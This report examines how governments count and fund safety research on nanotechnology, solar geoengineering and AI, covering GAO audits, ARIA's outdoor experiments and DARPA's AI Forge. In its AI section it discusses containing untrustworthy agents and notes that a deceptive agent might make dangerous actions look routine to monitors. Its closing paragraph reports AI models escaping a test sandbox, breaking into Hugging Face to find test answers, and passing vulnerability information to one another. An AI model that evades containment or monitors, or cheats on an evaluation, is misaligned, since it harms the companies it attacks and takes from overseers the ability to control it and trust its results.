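Officials at first estimated that the government spent $100 million a year on research related to nanotechnology's risks. Critics objected that some of this work had no obvious connection with risk, and in 2005 the National Nanotechnology Initiative published a stricter estimate of $38.5 million for fiscal 2006. It did not say which projects it had counted.

Maynard's group therefore collected project descriptions from the funding agencies and sorted them. For 2005 it found $30.6 million of research with some relevance to risk, of which only $10.8 million was highly relevant, meaning it dealt specifically with the health or environmental risks of engineered nanomaterials. The rest included work on new applications and studies of accidental nanoparticles, such as those in welding fumes. The group's count differed most from the official estimate for the National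 Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university science outside medicine. Of the $24 million in the official estimate for NSF, Maynard counted $2.5 million as highly relevant.

Maynard's total was probably somewhat low because several agencies had not been forthcoming, and the two estimates covered slightly different periods. But these problems could hardly explain a gap of nearly $28 million. Maynard and Clayton Teague, who directed the NNI's coordination office, were largely counting different things. Teague told Physics Today that the government had spent $35 million on risk research in 2005 and that the amount had grown steadily since 2001.

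GAO then examined the 119 projects that the five main funding agencies had reported as safety research for 2006. It concluded that 22 of them, worth $6.5 million of the $37 million total, were not primarily about the risks of nanotechnology. NSF had funded 20 of these and NIOSH two. Many applied nanotechnology to other hazards, for example to filter water, clean up polluted soil or detect toxic gas in a workplace. These aims are worthwhile, but developing a water filter does not establish whether the particles in it are toxic.

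GAO blamed the reporting system. Until 2004 the NNI had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment, and agencies had started many of the 22 projects under it. The NNI dropped that category when it adopted new ones for fiscal 2005. Programme managers told GAO that they had put the projects under safety because no other category fitted better. Agencies also had no guidance on how to divide a project with several purposes among categories.

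The reporting system also missed some real safety research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had used its operating funds to pay for 15 studies of possible health risks, including one on whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. None of them appeared in the total, because the FDA had no research budget to report.

The White House science office accepted most of GAO's findings but called the classification "open to reasonable, different interpretations". It also doubted that more detailed guidance would improve coordination. In its 2012 follow-up, GAO found that agencies still lacked detailed guidance. For 18 percent of the 2010 projects GAO reviewed, it was not clear that the work was mainly about risk.

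By then the government had also published a much longer list, in the NNI's safety research strategy of February 2008. It named 246 projects from fiscal 2006, including work on measuring instruments and medical applications. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, welcomed it as the first detailed list the NNI had provided (Denison 2008). Maynard reviewed the list and found $13 million of highly relevant research, about a fifth of the amount the strategy claimed.

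| Who counted | What they counted for 2006 | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| NNI safety strategy | 246 projects, including instruments and medical applications | about 65 |
| NNI budget report | Projects that agencies classed as mainly about risk | 37.7 |
| GAO | The 97 projects from five agencies that passed its review | 30.5 |
| Maynard | Research highly relevant to risk | 13 |

### The argument over the 2008 strategy

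The NNI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the strategy. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy* concluded that the document should not be considered a risk research strategy. The strategy had no clear goals or plan for reaching them, did not estimate the cost of the work, and made nobody accountable for the results. Most of the 246 projects concerned basic nanoscience or new applications, so the committee thought it misleading to use them as evidence that agencies were meeting research needs. Carolyn Cairns of Consumers Union told the committee that agencies had "shoe-horned" unrelated projects into the list.

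The committee thought the problem arose because the agencies had written the strategy themselves. Agencies have an interest in showing that their current work is relevant, so they tend to ask what research they can do with their existing capabilities instead of what research is needed. The NNI also had to promote nanotechnology while ensuring its safety. The committee compared it to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose promotional and regulatory roles Congress had separated, and suggested that Congress consider a similar separation for the NNI.

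The government replied within weeks. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009) argued that the committee had judged a broad strategy as if it were an implementation plan, which individual agencies would have to write. It listed the workshops, public meetings and comment periods that the committee had played down. It also defended counting medical research as safety research. Agencies, it said, had included only the small share of each project's budget that paid for work such as toxicity tests, and the FDA would never approve a nanoparticle drug without those tests.

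The point about medical research is fair, because a toxicity test is safety research even if its purpose is to get a drug approved. But a test of a cancer drug may reveal little about silver in clothing, and the reply did not show that the projects as a whole would answer regulators' most urgent questions. In February 2009, the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Statement in Response to NRC Report* added that agencies had invested at least $58.6 million in safety research in 2008, nearly double the 2005 figure. This was a weak answer to critics who objected to what such totals included.

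### When a share of the budget becomes a target

The misclassified projects show how easily an agency could meet a spending target without doing more safety research. No agency had to meet such a target in 2006, and GAO did not accuse any of inflating its figures.

Maynard proposed in 2008 that at least 10 percent of the government's nanotechnology research budget should go to safety. NSF had reported spending $21 million on safety, or 6 percent of its nanotechnology budget of about $350 million. A 10 percent minimum would have been $35 million. NSF could have found the other $14 million by cancelling other work and funding new toxicity studies, or it could have reclassified $14 million of existing research on filters, sensors and drug carriers as safety research. Reclassifying would have cost nothing, left existing grants in place, and been easy to defend, since almost any study of a material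 reveals something about its hazards. NSF would then have reported 10 percent, while the research that GAO accepted as safety work stayed at $14.7 million, or about 4 percent.

This temptation grows with the size of the target, which matters for the proposal that a third of AI research budgets go to safety. To guard against it, Maynard attached a condition to the 10 percent that at least $50 million a year go to specific questions that regulators and companies urgently needed answered, and not become "a general pot of money". An auditor can check whether a project addresses a question on a published list much more easily than whether it is relevant to safety in general.

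Maynard also wanted safety agencies to lead the work. GAO's results partly support this. GAO accepted all 10 projects from the Environmental Protection Agency and 21 of NIOSH's 23, but only 46 of NSF's 66. But it also accepted all 20 projects from the National Institutes of Health and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), neither of which is mainly a safety agency. Most of the rejected projects came from NSF, which had the broadest mission and the most safety money.

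A strict definition can make useful work look worthless. NIST told GAO that its research on measuring nanomaterials, which safety studies depend on, was far larger than the amount it reported as safety research. Maynard's 2006 report dealt with this by giving two totals, one for highly relevant research and one for everything with some bearing on risk. An agency can then get credit for less relevant research without presenting it as highly relevant.

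### What the research produced

Some of the most useful results were tools for other researchers. In 2008 NIST issued gold particles in three carefully measured sizes, so that laboratories could check their instruments and compare results. The same year, the standards body ASTM International published test methods for nanoparticles, including one that checks whether they burst red blood cells. Worldwide, researchers published 179 papers on the health and environmental effects of engineered nanomaterials in 2005 and 791 in 2009.

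NIOSH used such research to recommend limits on what workers breathe, though these do not bind employers. In 2011 it recommended a limit of 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre of air for nanosized titanium dioxide, an eighth of its limit for larger particles. In 2013 it recommended a limit of one microgram per cubic metre for carbon nanotubes, one five-thousandth of the legal limit for breathable dust from synthetic graphite, another form of carbon. These differences confirmed that data on a bulk material can be a poor guide to its nanoscale form.

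In 2006, Maynard's group listed about 300 consumer products that claimed to use nanotechnology, and by April 2008 it listed more than 600. About a third of the 2006 products were meant to be eaten or put on the skin. Yet the group's inventory of research listed 24 projects on the lungs, five on the skin and none on the gut. None of the 97 projects that GAO accepted focused on the general public's exposure to nanomaterials, whether from consumer products or from industry.

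Companies did not have to show that a product advertised as nanotechnology contained nanomaterials. In 2006 a German firm recalled Magic Nano, a spray for sealing glass and tiles, after users had trouble breathing and some went to hospital. It later appeared that the spray contained no nanoparticles.

Maynard wrote that year that there was no well-documented case of engineered nanomaterials harming people or the environment, but that nobody had been looking for such harm systematically. Although about 30 percent of the products on the 2006 list used silver, NIOSH did not recommend a separate exposure limit for silver nanomaterials until 2021. That same year, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide safe as a food additive, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. Up to half of the particles in the additive are nanosized, and people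 had been eating it for decades.

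## Solar geoengineering: public research on a technology that may never be used

Companies were selling nanomaterials before anyone had studied most of their risks. Governments still have time to study the dangers of solar geoengineering before anyone uses it on a scale that could change the climate. But hundreds of researchers have asked governments not to fund the field. Many opponents fear that studying the technology will make its use more likely.

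### Two ways to reflect sunlight

Experts generally consider two methods the most feasible, according to GAO's *Solar Geoengineering* (2026). In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft or balloons would release small particles, or a gas that forms them, such as sulphur dioxide, high above the Earth, where the particles would reflect some sunlight into space. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, the Earth's surface was 0.2 to 0.6°C cooler for about a year, according to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). In marine cloud brightening, ships or barges would spray fine seawater into low clouds over the ocean to make them reflect more light. This could cool a region, such as the waters around a coral reef.

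The evidence is stronger for stratospheric injection than for cloud brightening. The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) found substantial evidence, from models and volcanic eruptions, that stratospheric injection could cool the whole planet, but great uncertainty about its regional effects. Cloud brightening depends on processes too small for global climate models to include directly.

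Both methods would leave carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic. In one set of models, stratospheric injection held temperatures steady while carbon dioxide rose, but average global rainfall fell. Injection could also damage the ozone layer or disrupt the Indian monsoon. If a drought followed, natural variation in rainfall would make it hard to tell whether the programme had caused it.

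The particles do not stay up for long, so a programme would have to keep replacing them. If it stopped suddenly, the warming it had been offsetting would return quickly, a hazard known as termination shock. Suppose, hypothetically, that a programme offsets 1°C of warming that would otherwise have built up over 50 years, at 0.02°C a year. If that warming returned over five years, temperatures would rise by 0.2°C a year, ten times as fast. Supporters cite the same short lifetime as an advantage, because a government could stop a programme that went wrong and its effects would soon fade. This is true of a small programme, but stopping a large one would be dangerous unless countries had cut their emissions in the meantime.

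### The American plan

The National Academies recommended in 2021 that the United States spend $100 million to $200 million on research over five years, plus about 20 percent more on governance and public engagement. The programme was to include "exit ramps", points at which the government could end it. *New Report Says U.S. Should Cautiously Pursue Solar Geoengineering Research* (Lowry, 2021) adds that the research should not be designed to advance deployment. Researchers should release material outdoors only when laboratory studies, models and observations of volcanoes could not provide the data, and in much smaller amounts than common sources such as fireworks or commercial aircraft emit. Chris Field, who chaired the committee, said the programme might conclude that solar geoengineering did not deserve further consideration.

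The government did not follow this plan. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) puts all US government spending and commitments since 2007 at $26.5 million. Even if agencies had spent all of it after 2021, it would be about a quarter of the lowest amount recommended. For 2026 onwards, the tracker lists only $397,000 in US commitments.

State legislatures have been more active, mostly in trying to stop the technology. Many of their bills reflect a conspiracy theory that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals for controlling the weather or people's minds. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026), legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in the latest session to restrict geoengineering or weather modification, and one became law. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida now have bans. Florida's law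 forbids releasing substances into the air to affect the temperature, weather, climate or sunlight, which would probably cover outdoor cloud-brightening tests but not computer modeling.

### The British programme

The United Kingdom is now the largest public funder of solar geoengineering research. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also funds AI safety research, announced 22 projects in spring 2025 under a £56.8 million programme called Exploring Climate Cooling. Most release nothing into the air. Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, describes a team in the Philippines asking people who live below active volcanoes how eruptions changed their local weather, and another building drones to sample volcanic plumes. Other teams work on climate models, ethics and international governance.

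Five projects include outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* gives their status in 2026:

| Experiment | What the team does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice, Canada | Pumps seawater onto winter ice, where it freezes and thickens the ice | Began in January 2026; first year of tests complete |
| Clouds over the Great Barrier Reef | Sprays seawater into the air | Planned; follows earlier Australian-funded tests |
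| Clouds off the UK | Sprays seawater for 5 to 10 minutes at a time | Not before 2028, and only with further funding |
| Fog in the UK | Electrically charges a patch about the size of a tennis court | Assessing three sites; hopes to begin in winter 2027/28 |
| Mineral dust in the stratosphere | Sends up milligrams in a container and brings them back | Design and search for a site |

The effects of each experiment must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and no team may release anything toxic. Under ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, a team must consult local people and publish an independent environmental and legal assessment, and ARIA puts the experiment on hold if local support is too weak. A committee of outside experts then makes a recommendation, but ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision. ARIA is therefore judging its own project, although it publishes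 the committee's advice and the members may criticise the decision in public. ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025) records that the committee sent its recommendations on the Arctic experiment on 9 December 2025 and the chief executive replied nine days later.

SRM360 excludes ice thickening from its totals because it considers the method related to solar geoengineering but not a form of it. ARIA has not yet funded an outdoor test of either of the two main methods.

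The 24-hour rule also limits what the experiments can reveal. Researchers tested recombinant DNA by giving mice doses far larger than any accident would deliver, but an equivalent test of stratospheric injection would change the climate. Small experiments can improve the models by showing how droplets and particles behave. Evidence about effects on monsoons must come from those models and from volcanic eruptions. Some of the most important uncertainty would probably remain until somebody used the technology.

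### The case against paying for research

The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement asks governments not to fund development of the technology. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the demand more broadly, as an end to public funding for scientific research in the field. Unlike the broader ban, a ban on funding development could still allow a study of ozone damage. But officials would have to decide how to classify a study of how particles spread, which helps both to predict harm and to design a sprayer.

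Opponents fear that politicians and companies will treat the research as a reason to delay cutting emissions. But in an experiment with more than 650 people, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found that participants who learned about stratospheric injection did more to reduce emissions than those who did not, apparently because they saw it as a threat. This is useful evidence about public opinion, but weak evidence about how an oil company or a government looking for an excuse would act. SRM360 has found no sign that fossil fuel interests are funding the field, though some funders do not disclose everything. The research also takes very little money from emission cuts. The world spent about $44 million a year on solar geoengineering between 2021 and 2025, while investment in clean energy passed $2 trillion in 2025.

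A second fear is that research builds a constituency for use. Scientists who spend ten years on a spraying system have reasons to want a larger test, and each successful test makes the next one easier to justify. The National Academies accepted that a programme could "create a community invested in moving toward deployment" and make the technology look legitimate. (An economic model discussed later shows a related effect, in which safety research leads to riskier use.)

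Annual spending on the field grew from less than $6 million in 2020 to more than $60 million in 2025, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), and more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Iceland in October 2026. But governments provided only about a third of the money up to 2025, according to SRM360, and almost all the rest came from philanthropists and investors. A constituency for solar geoengineering would have formed without public funding, although it might have been smaller and less respectable. It might also have been less critical, because public funders have tended to support more sceptical research than private ones (Harvard's Salata Institute, 2024).

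Consent is the hardest problem for supporters of research, because a programme would affect everyone and no experiment can show who has the right to approve it. More than 99 percent of research funding has come from richer countries, mostly in Europe and North America. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other parties. The participants could not agree in any of them on how to govern stratospheric injection. Those playing governments exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports an argument by legal scholars that international law weighs against using solar geoengineering. The National Academies found in 2021 that international law did not prohibit or significantly limit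 research.

Trish Lavery, who led a related ARIA-funded study, replies that even a country opposed to geoengineering "might want to know what it means if it's done to you." This is a good argument for monitoring, studies of side effects and grants to scientists in poorer countries, because a country that would refuse consent still needs to detect somebody else's programme and estimate the damage. It is a much weaker argument for work on better sprayers. Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, argues more broadly that people should weigh the risks of research against those of the 2.8°C or more of warming that current policies would bring.

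### Harvard's balloon and Stardust's particle

Public opposition has stopped several university experiments. In 2015 Harvard researchers began planning the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, which would have released chalk-like particles from a high-altitude balloon to measure how they spread and reflected light. Foundations and wealthy donors paid for most of it. The team gave up a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and abandoned the project in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, learned from the *New York Times* that a University of Washington test was spraying salt particles from an old aircraft carrier, and unanimously halted it.

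Companies have been harder to stop. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released sulphur dioxide from balloons since 2022 and funds the launches by selling "cooling credits". After Mexico announced that it would ban the practice, the company moved its launches to the United States, where they were continuing in February 2026. It had released only about 0.1 tons in total by 2025, but it did so without the kind of public review that ARIA requires even for an experiment that makes a patch of fog.

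Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, is far better funded. It raised $15 million in 2023 and $60 million in 2025, together 28 percent of all known money for the field. Hiar (2026) reports in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* that for most of that time the company kept its particle secret and required outside scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before studying the technology. It also did early outdoor work without announcing it. SRM360's *Stardust* lists this work as an outdoor experiment, while the company calls it an equipment check using materials such as the white smoke used in air shows.

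On 14 May 2026 Stardust disclosed that its particles were half-micron spheres of amorphous silica, a common food additive. A second version has a calcium carbonate core. The company published six papers before peer review and is seeking patents.

SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* collected reactions from specialists. David Keith of the University of Chicago liked the work on coatings but thought the method of dispersing the particles was still "a few orders of magnitude" short of practical use. Ali Akherati, of the research group Reflective, pointed out that Stardust had measured chemical reactions at room temperature, whereas the stratosphere is much colder. Sulphuric acid already in the stratosphere would also coat the particles, which might then behave much like the sulphate they are meant to improve on.

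Much of the knowledge about solar geoengineering would probably remain open without public money, although supporters of public research often warn that companies will own it if governments stay out. Stardust's years of secrecy support that warning, but its later disclosure weakens it. The company had a commercial reason to publish, because it plans to sell to governments, which are unlikely to buy a particle they cannot examine. Daniele Visioni of Cornell University noted that scientists had already studied both silica and calcite in the open literature. Philanthropists have also funded more of the field than companies have.

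A better argument for public research is that somebody has to check what companies claim. Stardust can choose which results to release and when, and Visioni worries that companies in its position may withhold negative ones. According to SRM360, Stardust also funds some university researchers, which leaves fewer experts who can judge its work independently. ARIA's teams, by contrast, must publish all their experimental data and let anyone use their patents for research for free. But these terms do not bind a company that takes no money from ARIA and builds on none of its patents.

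In a 2023 presentation to investors, Stardust forecast full-scale deployment as soon as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. The company says this no longer reflects its thinking. It has since lobbied the US government, according to DW. In April 2026 it published its own safety principles (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). A government with no experts in the field would have to judge Stardust's product by the company's own tests and standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays for confirmatory research to avoid depending on reactor companies in this way.

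## Artificial intelligence: programmes in the United States

Unlike solar geoengineering, which is still mostly a proposal, AI is already in wide use, so governments can no longer finish the safety research before deployment. They can still do some of it before AI is used where a single failure could kill people, and before companies build much more capable systems. The United States used to support such research mainly through ordinary university grants. Since 2025 it has also supported it as a matter of national security through AI Forge, a programme that aims to make AI reliable enough for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

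### What NSF funded before 2025

NSF created a few programmes specifically on trust in AI. One of them, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which a private foundation partly funded, supported work on the safety of systems that learn from data. Another dealt with fairness, and NSF also set up a research institute for trustworthy AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, focused programmes like these received about $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million NSF spent on AI research.

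Some of NSF's general grants also went to safety, but NSF published no breakdown, so the Federation estimated one. It searched for AI grants that NSF's computing directorate made in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and found about 1,000 a year, many of them not really about AI. It drew 100 at random from each year, read their titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by subject.

| Subject | Example of work that would count | Estimated share of the directorate's AI funding |
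|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Choosing training data so that an image-recognition model does not rely on misleading patterns | about 6% |
| Interpretability | Finding which features of a résumé raise its score in a ranking program | about 2% |
| Fairness | Training racial or gender bias out of a model | about 2% |
| Privacy | Training a model without using private data | under 1% in 2018, 5 or 6% by 2022 |

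Together these subjects received between 10 and 15 percent of the money each year, with no clear trend. The Federation of American Scientists warned that the estimates depended on personal judgment, and they also rely on small numbers of grants. Even if all 500 sampled grants had been about AI, 2 percent would be only ten grants, and sampling error means the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 percent. The sample shows that interpretability was a minor subject at NSF, but it is too small to show whether its share was growing.

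The categories were also broad. A study of a résumé-ranking program counts as interpretability research, but it may reveal little about a large language model. The Federation advised NSF to pay particular attention to large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that companies were beginning to sell.

### The arguments for a federal programme

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what an "AI Action Plan" should contain. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued that the government should fund safety research even though companies around the world were spending trillions of dollars on AI, because the kind of research matters more than the amount of money. Companies were looking for commercial applications, it said, so they had made AI far more capable without comparable progress in robustness, interpretability or security.

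IFP proposed a "grand challenge" in interpretability, comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project, to map how AI models process information when they use a particular ability. Defence agencies could coordinate it. They would specify what they needed to understand about a model, then offer prizes or promise in advance to buy any method that met the specification.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* predicted that companies would fix faults that drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, but would probably leave three gaps. Research into why larger models develop unexpected abilities is expensive and earns little in the short term. Protecting AI systems against hackers working for a foreign state may take years, and companies may not coordinate without a clear customer. When many AI agents (systems that carry out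 tasks on their own) interact and cause harm, it may be unclear who is liable. Economic theory predicts much the same gaps.

A third proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, based its argument mainly on timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested in 2025 that it might take five to ten years to reliably understand a model's internal workings, while some forecasters expected AI with general human-level abilities as early as 2027. If both were right, the government would have to choose between using very powerful systems that nobody understood and delaying their use while other countries went ahead.

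The memo also described possible uses for interpretability. One was model editing, in which engineers change a fact stored in a model, such as the name of a head of government, without retraining the whole model. Existing methods often damage the model's performance on other tasks. Engineers who understood how the model stored facts could make the change with fewer side effects. Similar knowledge might help them remove dangerous information from a model, or work out why carefully worded requests can get past its safeguards.

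These are sensible uses, but the first would improve an ordinary commercial product. The memo also credited the companies that build the most advanced models with recent progress in interpretability. Since companies already work on interpretability, the case for public money has to be that they do too little of it, keep too much of it private, or study the wrong questions. The memo acknowledged that some researchers doubt interpretability will work, and also recommended research on testing and control.

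All three proposals presented safety research as a way to get AI into use sooner. The Federation cited a poll in which only 32 percent of Americans trusted AI, and a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders would not adopt unpredictable systems. The reactor research eventually had a similar effect, because better data allowed some plants to raise their power, but the Atomic Energy Commission did not choose its experiments for that purpose. An agency that wants to use a technology may be less keen on research that could show it should wait.

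In one of its recommendations, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (the ability to withstand deliberate attack), led by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, together with CAISI and NSF.

### Fifteen challenges

DARPA began by holding a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of problems, which DARPA's *AI Forge* set out in June as fifteen challenges for university researchers.

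| Area | The five challenges, in general terms |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find what causes a model's decisions; trace failures that develop over many steps; automate explanations; follow an agent's plans and actions; judge scientific results that exceed human expertise |
| Control | Make models recognise when they are unsure and ask for help; record where every part of a system came from; contain agents; correct them while they work; design tests that predict real performance |
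| Adversarial robustness | Withstand tampering with training data; resist attackers who learn from each attempt; protect groups of agents when some are compromised; secure systems that keep learning; measure robustness credibly |

The first interpretability challenge is to distinguish correlation from cause. Many existing methods can show that a feature inside a model was active when the model made a decision. A military operator needs to know whether that feature caused the decision, and whether it would do so again under stress. Researchers can test this by changing the feature and observing whether the decision changes, but DARPA wants methods that work on large models outside a laboratory.

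The challenge on containing agents assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy. Checking every action before it happens is the safest approach, but it is slow. In a hypothetical case where an agent takes 10,000 actions and each check takes 10 seconds, checking them one after another would take nearly 28 hours. If only 1 percent of the actions could do serious harm, checking those alone would take about 17 minutes, and software could monitor the rest as they happened or audit a sample later. DARPA suggests this kind of arrangement, which works only if the system can tell which actions are dangerous. A deceptive agent would have an incentive to make dangerous actions look routine.

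DARPA defines control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent," which is broad enough to include alignment, although alignment is not one of the three areas. Britain's Alignment Project uses the term explicitly. The first control challenge addresses two standard alignment problems: developers may train a system towards a goal that does not quite match what they want, or the system may learn behaviour that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems.

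Meeting some of the challenges would also make AI more capable. One interpretability challenge is to advance AI systems that can plan and carry out scientific research on a computer, and to check their results. Another, under robustness, concerns systems that keep learning after deployment. An attacker could feed such a system misleading data until its behaviour changed. DARPA assumes that the military benefits of this learning outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make it secure, where a more cautious agency might not allow it. Securing it is still safety research, but anyone adding up the government's spending on AI safety will have to decide whether to count such projects, much as GAO did with nanotechnology.

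### Who chooses the projects

The programme's website, run by a company called GovSignals, lists thirteen government sponsors, all from defence and intelligence except NSF and CAISI. People disagree about whether AI safety research belongs in a national-security programme. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the nonprofit Riverside Research issues each call for proposals and negotiates the contracts. University teams first send a five-page abstract. A governing council invites some of them to present at a "Pitch Day", then chooses the winners, who have twelve months to do the work and demonstrate the results.

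CAISI usually tests AI models and develops standards, which is closer to product testing than to research. In AI Forge, it advises on what researchers should study. AI Forge's challenges on measuring robustness and predicting real performance could give CAISI better tests. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed a larger role, in which CAISI and other agencies would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, attack AI systems meant for high-stakes uses, and study the weaknesses they found.

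DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more, according to its request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026). The first round had a limit of $1.5 million per project, including staff and overheads but not computing, which applicants estimated separately. If the council made, for illustration, eight awards a year at that limit, they would cost $12 million. The Federation had suggested that agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money to security and reliability. For NSF alone, that would be about $40 million to $80 million a year, based on the earlier figure of nearly $800 million.

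Each university may submit only one abstract per round. This keeps the number of proposals manageable, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with its many AI researchers, gets the same single entry as a university with one small group. The limit matters less because researchers can join teams led from other universities. National laboratories cannot take part. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, which probably excludes some of the best candidates, since the field recruits from all over the world. Other foreign researchers can join a team if the government approves them.

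The rules on results are much more open. GovSignals tells applicants to expect to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change it. This licensing deals fairly well with the problem Arrow described, although foreign governments can use the results too.

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. Frequent revision and one-year projects suit a fast-moving subject, and they limit the loss if the council backs the wrong idea. LOFT's planners, by contrast, had to redesign a half-built reactor when their research question changed. But a year is short for the fundamental research that DARPA says it wants, and a professor may hesitate to build a research group around a topic that could be off the list in six months.

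DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities in June. By late August the first round had closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The second round includes a fourth area, assurance, which covers checking difficult scientific results and deciding whether a system can still be trusted as conditions change. It also cuts the number of robustness challenges from five to two and adds a challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves. GovSignals said the next schedule would appear on 23 October. On 24 October, fifteen months after the AI Action Plan, DARPA's programme page still listed no awards. A project that began that week would not have to show results until autumn 2027.

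### Would companies do the work anyway?

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that its challenges "lack immediate commercial payoff" and that private industry therefore neglects them. NSF gives the same reason, which fits some of the challenges much better than others.

Public funding fits best where the research would help outsiders check an AI system, for example by finding the cause of a failure without the developer's access to the model's internal workings, or by measuring robustness more credibly. Some military needs, such as preventing an agent from mixing files at different levels of secrecy, also have few commercial equivalents.

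The argument for public funding is weaker for defending agents against attack. Any company that wants a bank to let an AI agent handle payments has to stop criminals from taking control of the agent, and can charge for that protection. Public money might still produce a better defence, or one that every company can use, but it might also replace work companies would have paid for.

DARPA wants to reduce the risk of research on these challenges until frontier AI companies find it worth investing in. It tells them that AI Forge offers a chance to gain credibility in national security and to help "shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Companies have to be involved because universities generally cannot build frontier models and need access to the companies' models. But the companies helped to choose the research questions, and if they also shape the verification methods,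 they will influence how the government judges their products. The open licences help with this problem because independent researchers can examine the methods and publish any faults they find.

### AI money in a falling science budget

AI Forge depends on universities that also rely on other federal grants. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee on 22 July 2026 that total federal funding for scientific research would fall in 2027. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios also announced $5 billion to promote the use of AI in science. The money, drawn from NSF, NASA and other agencies, is for research awards, scientific data and facilities.

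Committee members asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up. Kratsios did not know the details but said NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. Members also questioned a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, decide which proposals to fund. Kratsios defended the change as a response to a shortage of groundbreaking ideas. Thousands of scientists have opposed it.

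Using AI to discover a drug or a new material is not safety research, although some of the $5 billion could pay for better ways to check what AI systems produce. *Super Intelligence*, NSF's page on that research area, lists the aims of the agency's investments as new discoveries, a trained workforce, and American leadership and competitiveness. A university team that loses a general NSF grant and wins an AI Forge project may do no more safety research than before, and will do it on a shorter contract and on questions that defence agencies helped to choose.

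### A bill to offer prizes

Congress has considered a smaller, separate scheme. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* on 3 December 2025. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to start at least two prize competitions within 270 days of the bill becoming law. One would reward advances in interpretability relevant to widely used AI products, and another would reward capable models that resist attack in at least one application where failure would be serious. The department would have to consult NSF, NIST and others, and report to Congress within 180 days of the end of the first competition.

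The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025 would authorise $10 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, describes the money as "some of the first significant federal funding dedicated to foundational AI security science". The National Science Foundation had been spending about ten times the bill's yearly average on its trust-focused programmes. The bill went to the Senate's homeland security committee and was still there at the start of September 2026, according to its page on PolicySoup, which tracks legislation.

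With a prize, the government pays only for success and does not have to guess who will succeed. IFP, which favours prizes, says they work best where the organisers can state a clear goal. A clear goal is easier to set for robustness, because organisers can have skilled attackers try to break each model and count how often they succeed. Judges of an interpretability prize would have to decide whether an explanation of a model is true, and researchers have no agreed measure of that. The bill leaves the criteria to the department, which must consider how widely a method applies, how useful it is in practice and whether it is likely to lead to standards. Judges may reward an explanation that is easy to follow over one that is accurate. Contestants must also pay for their work before they know whether they will win, which favours companies over university groups unless the department awards money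 in stages.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, the day before Kratsios testified, OpenAI disclosed an incident that supporters of the bill quickly took up. The company had been testing how well two AI models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to have no internet connection. Without instructions from anyone at OpenAI, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. The attack lasted several days, and agents passed one another information about weaknesses in both companies' systems, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*.

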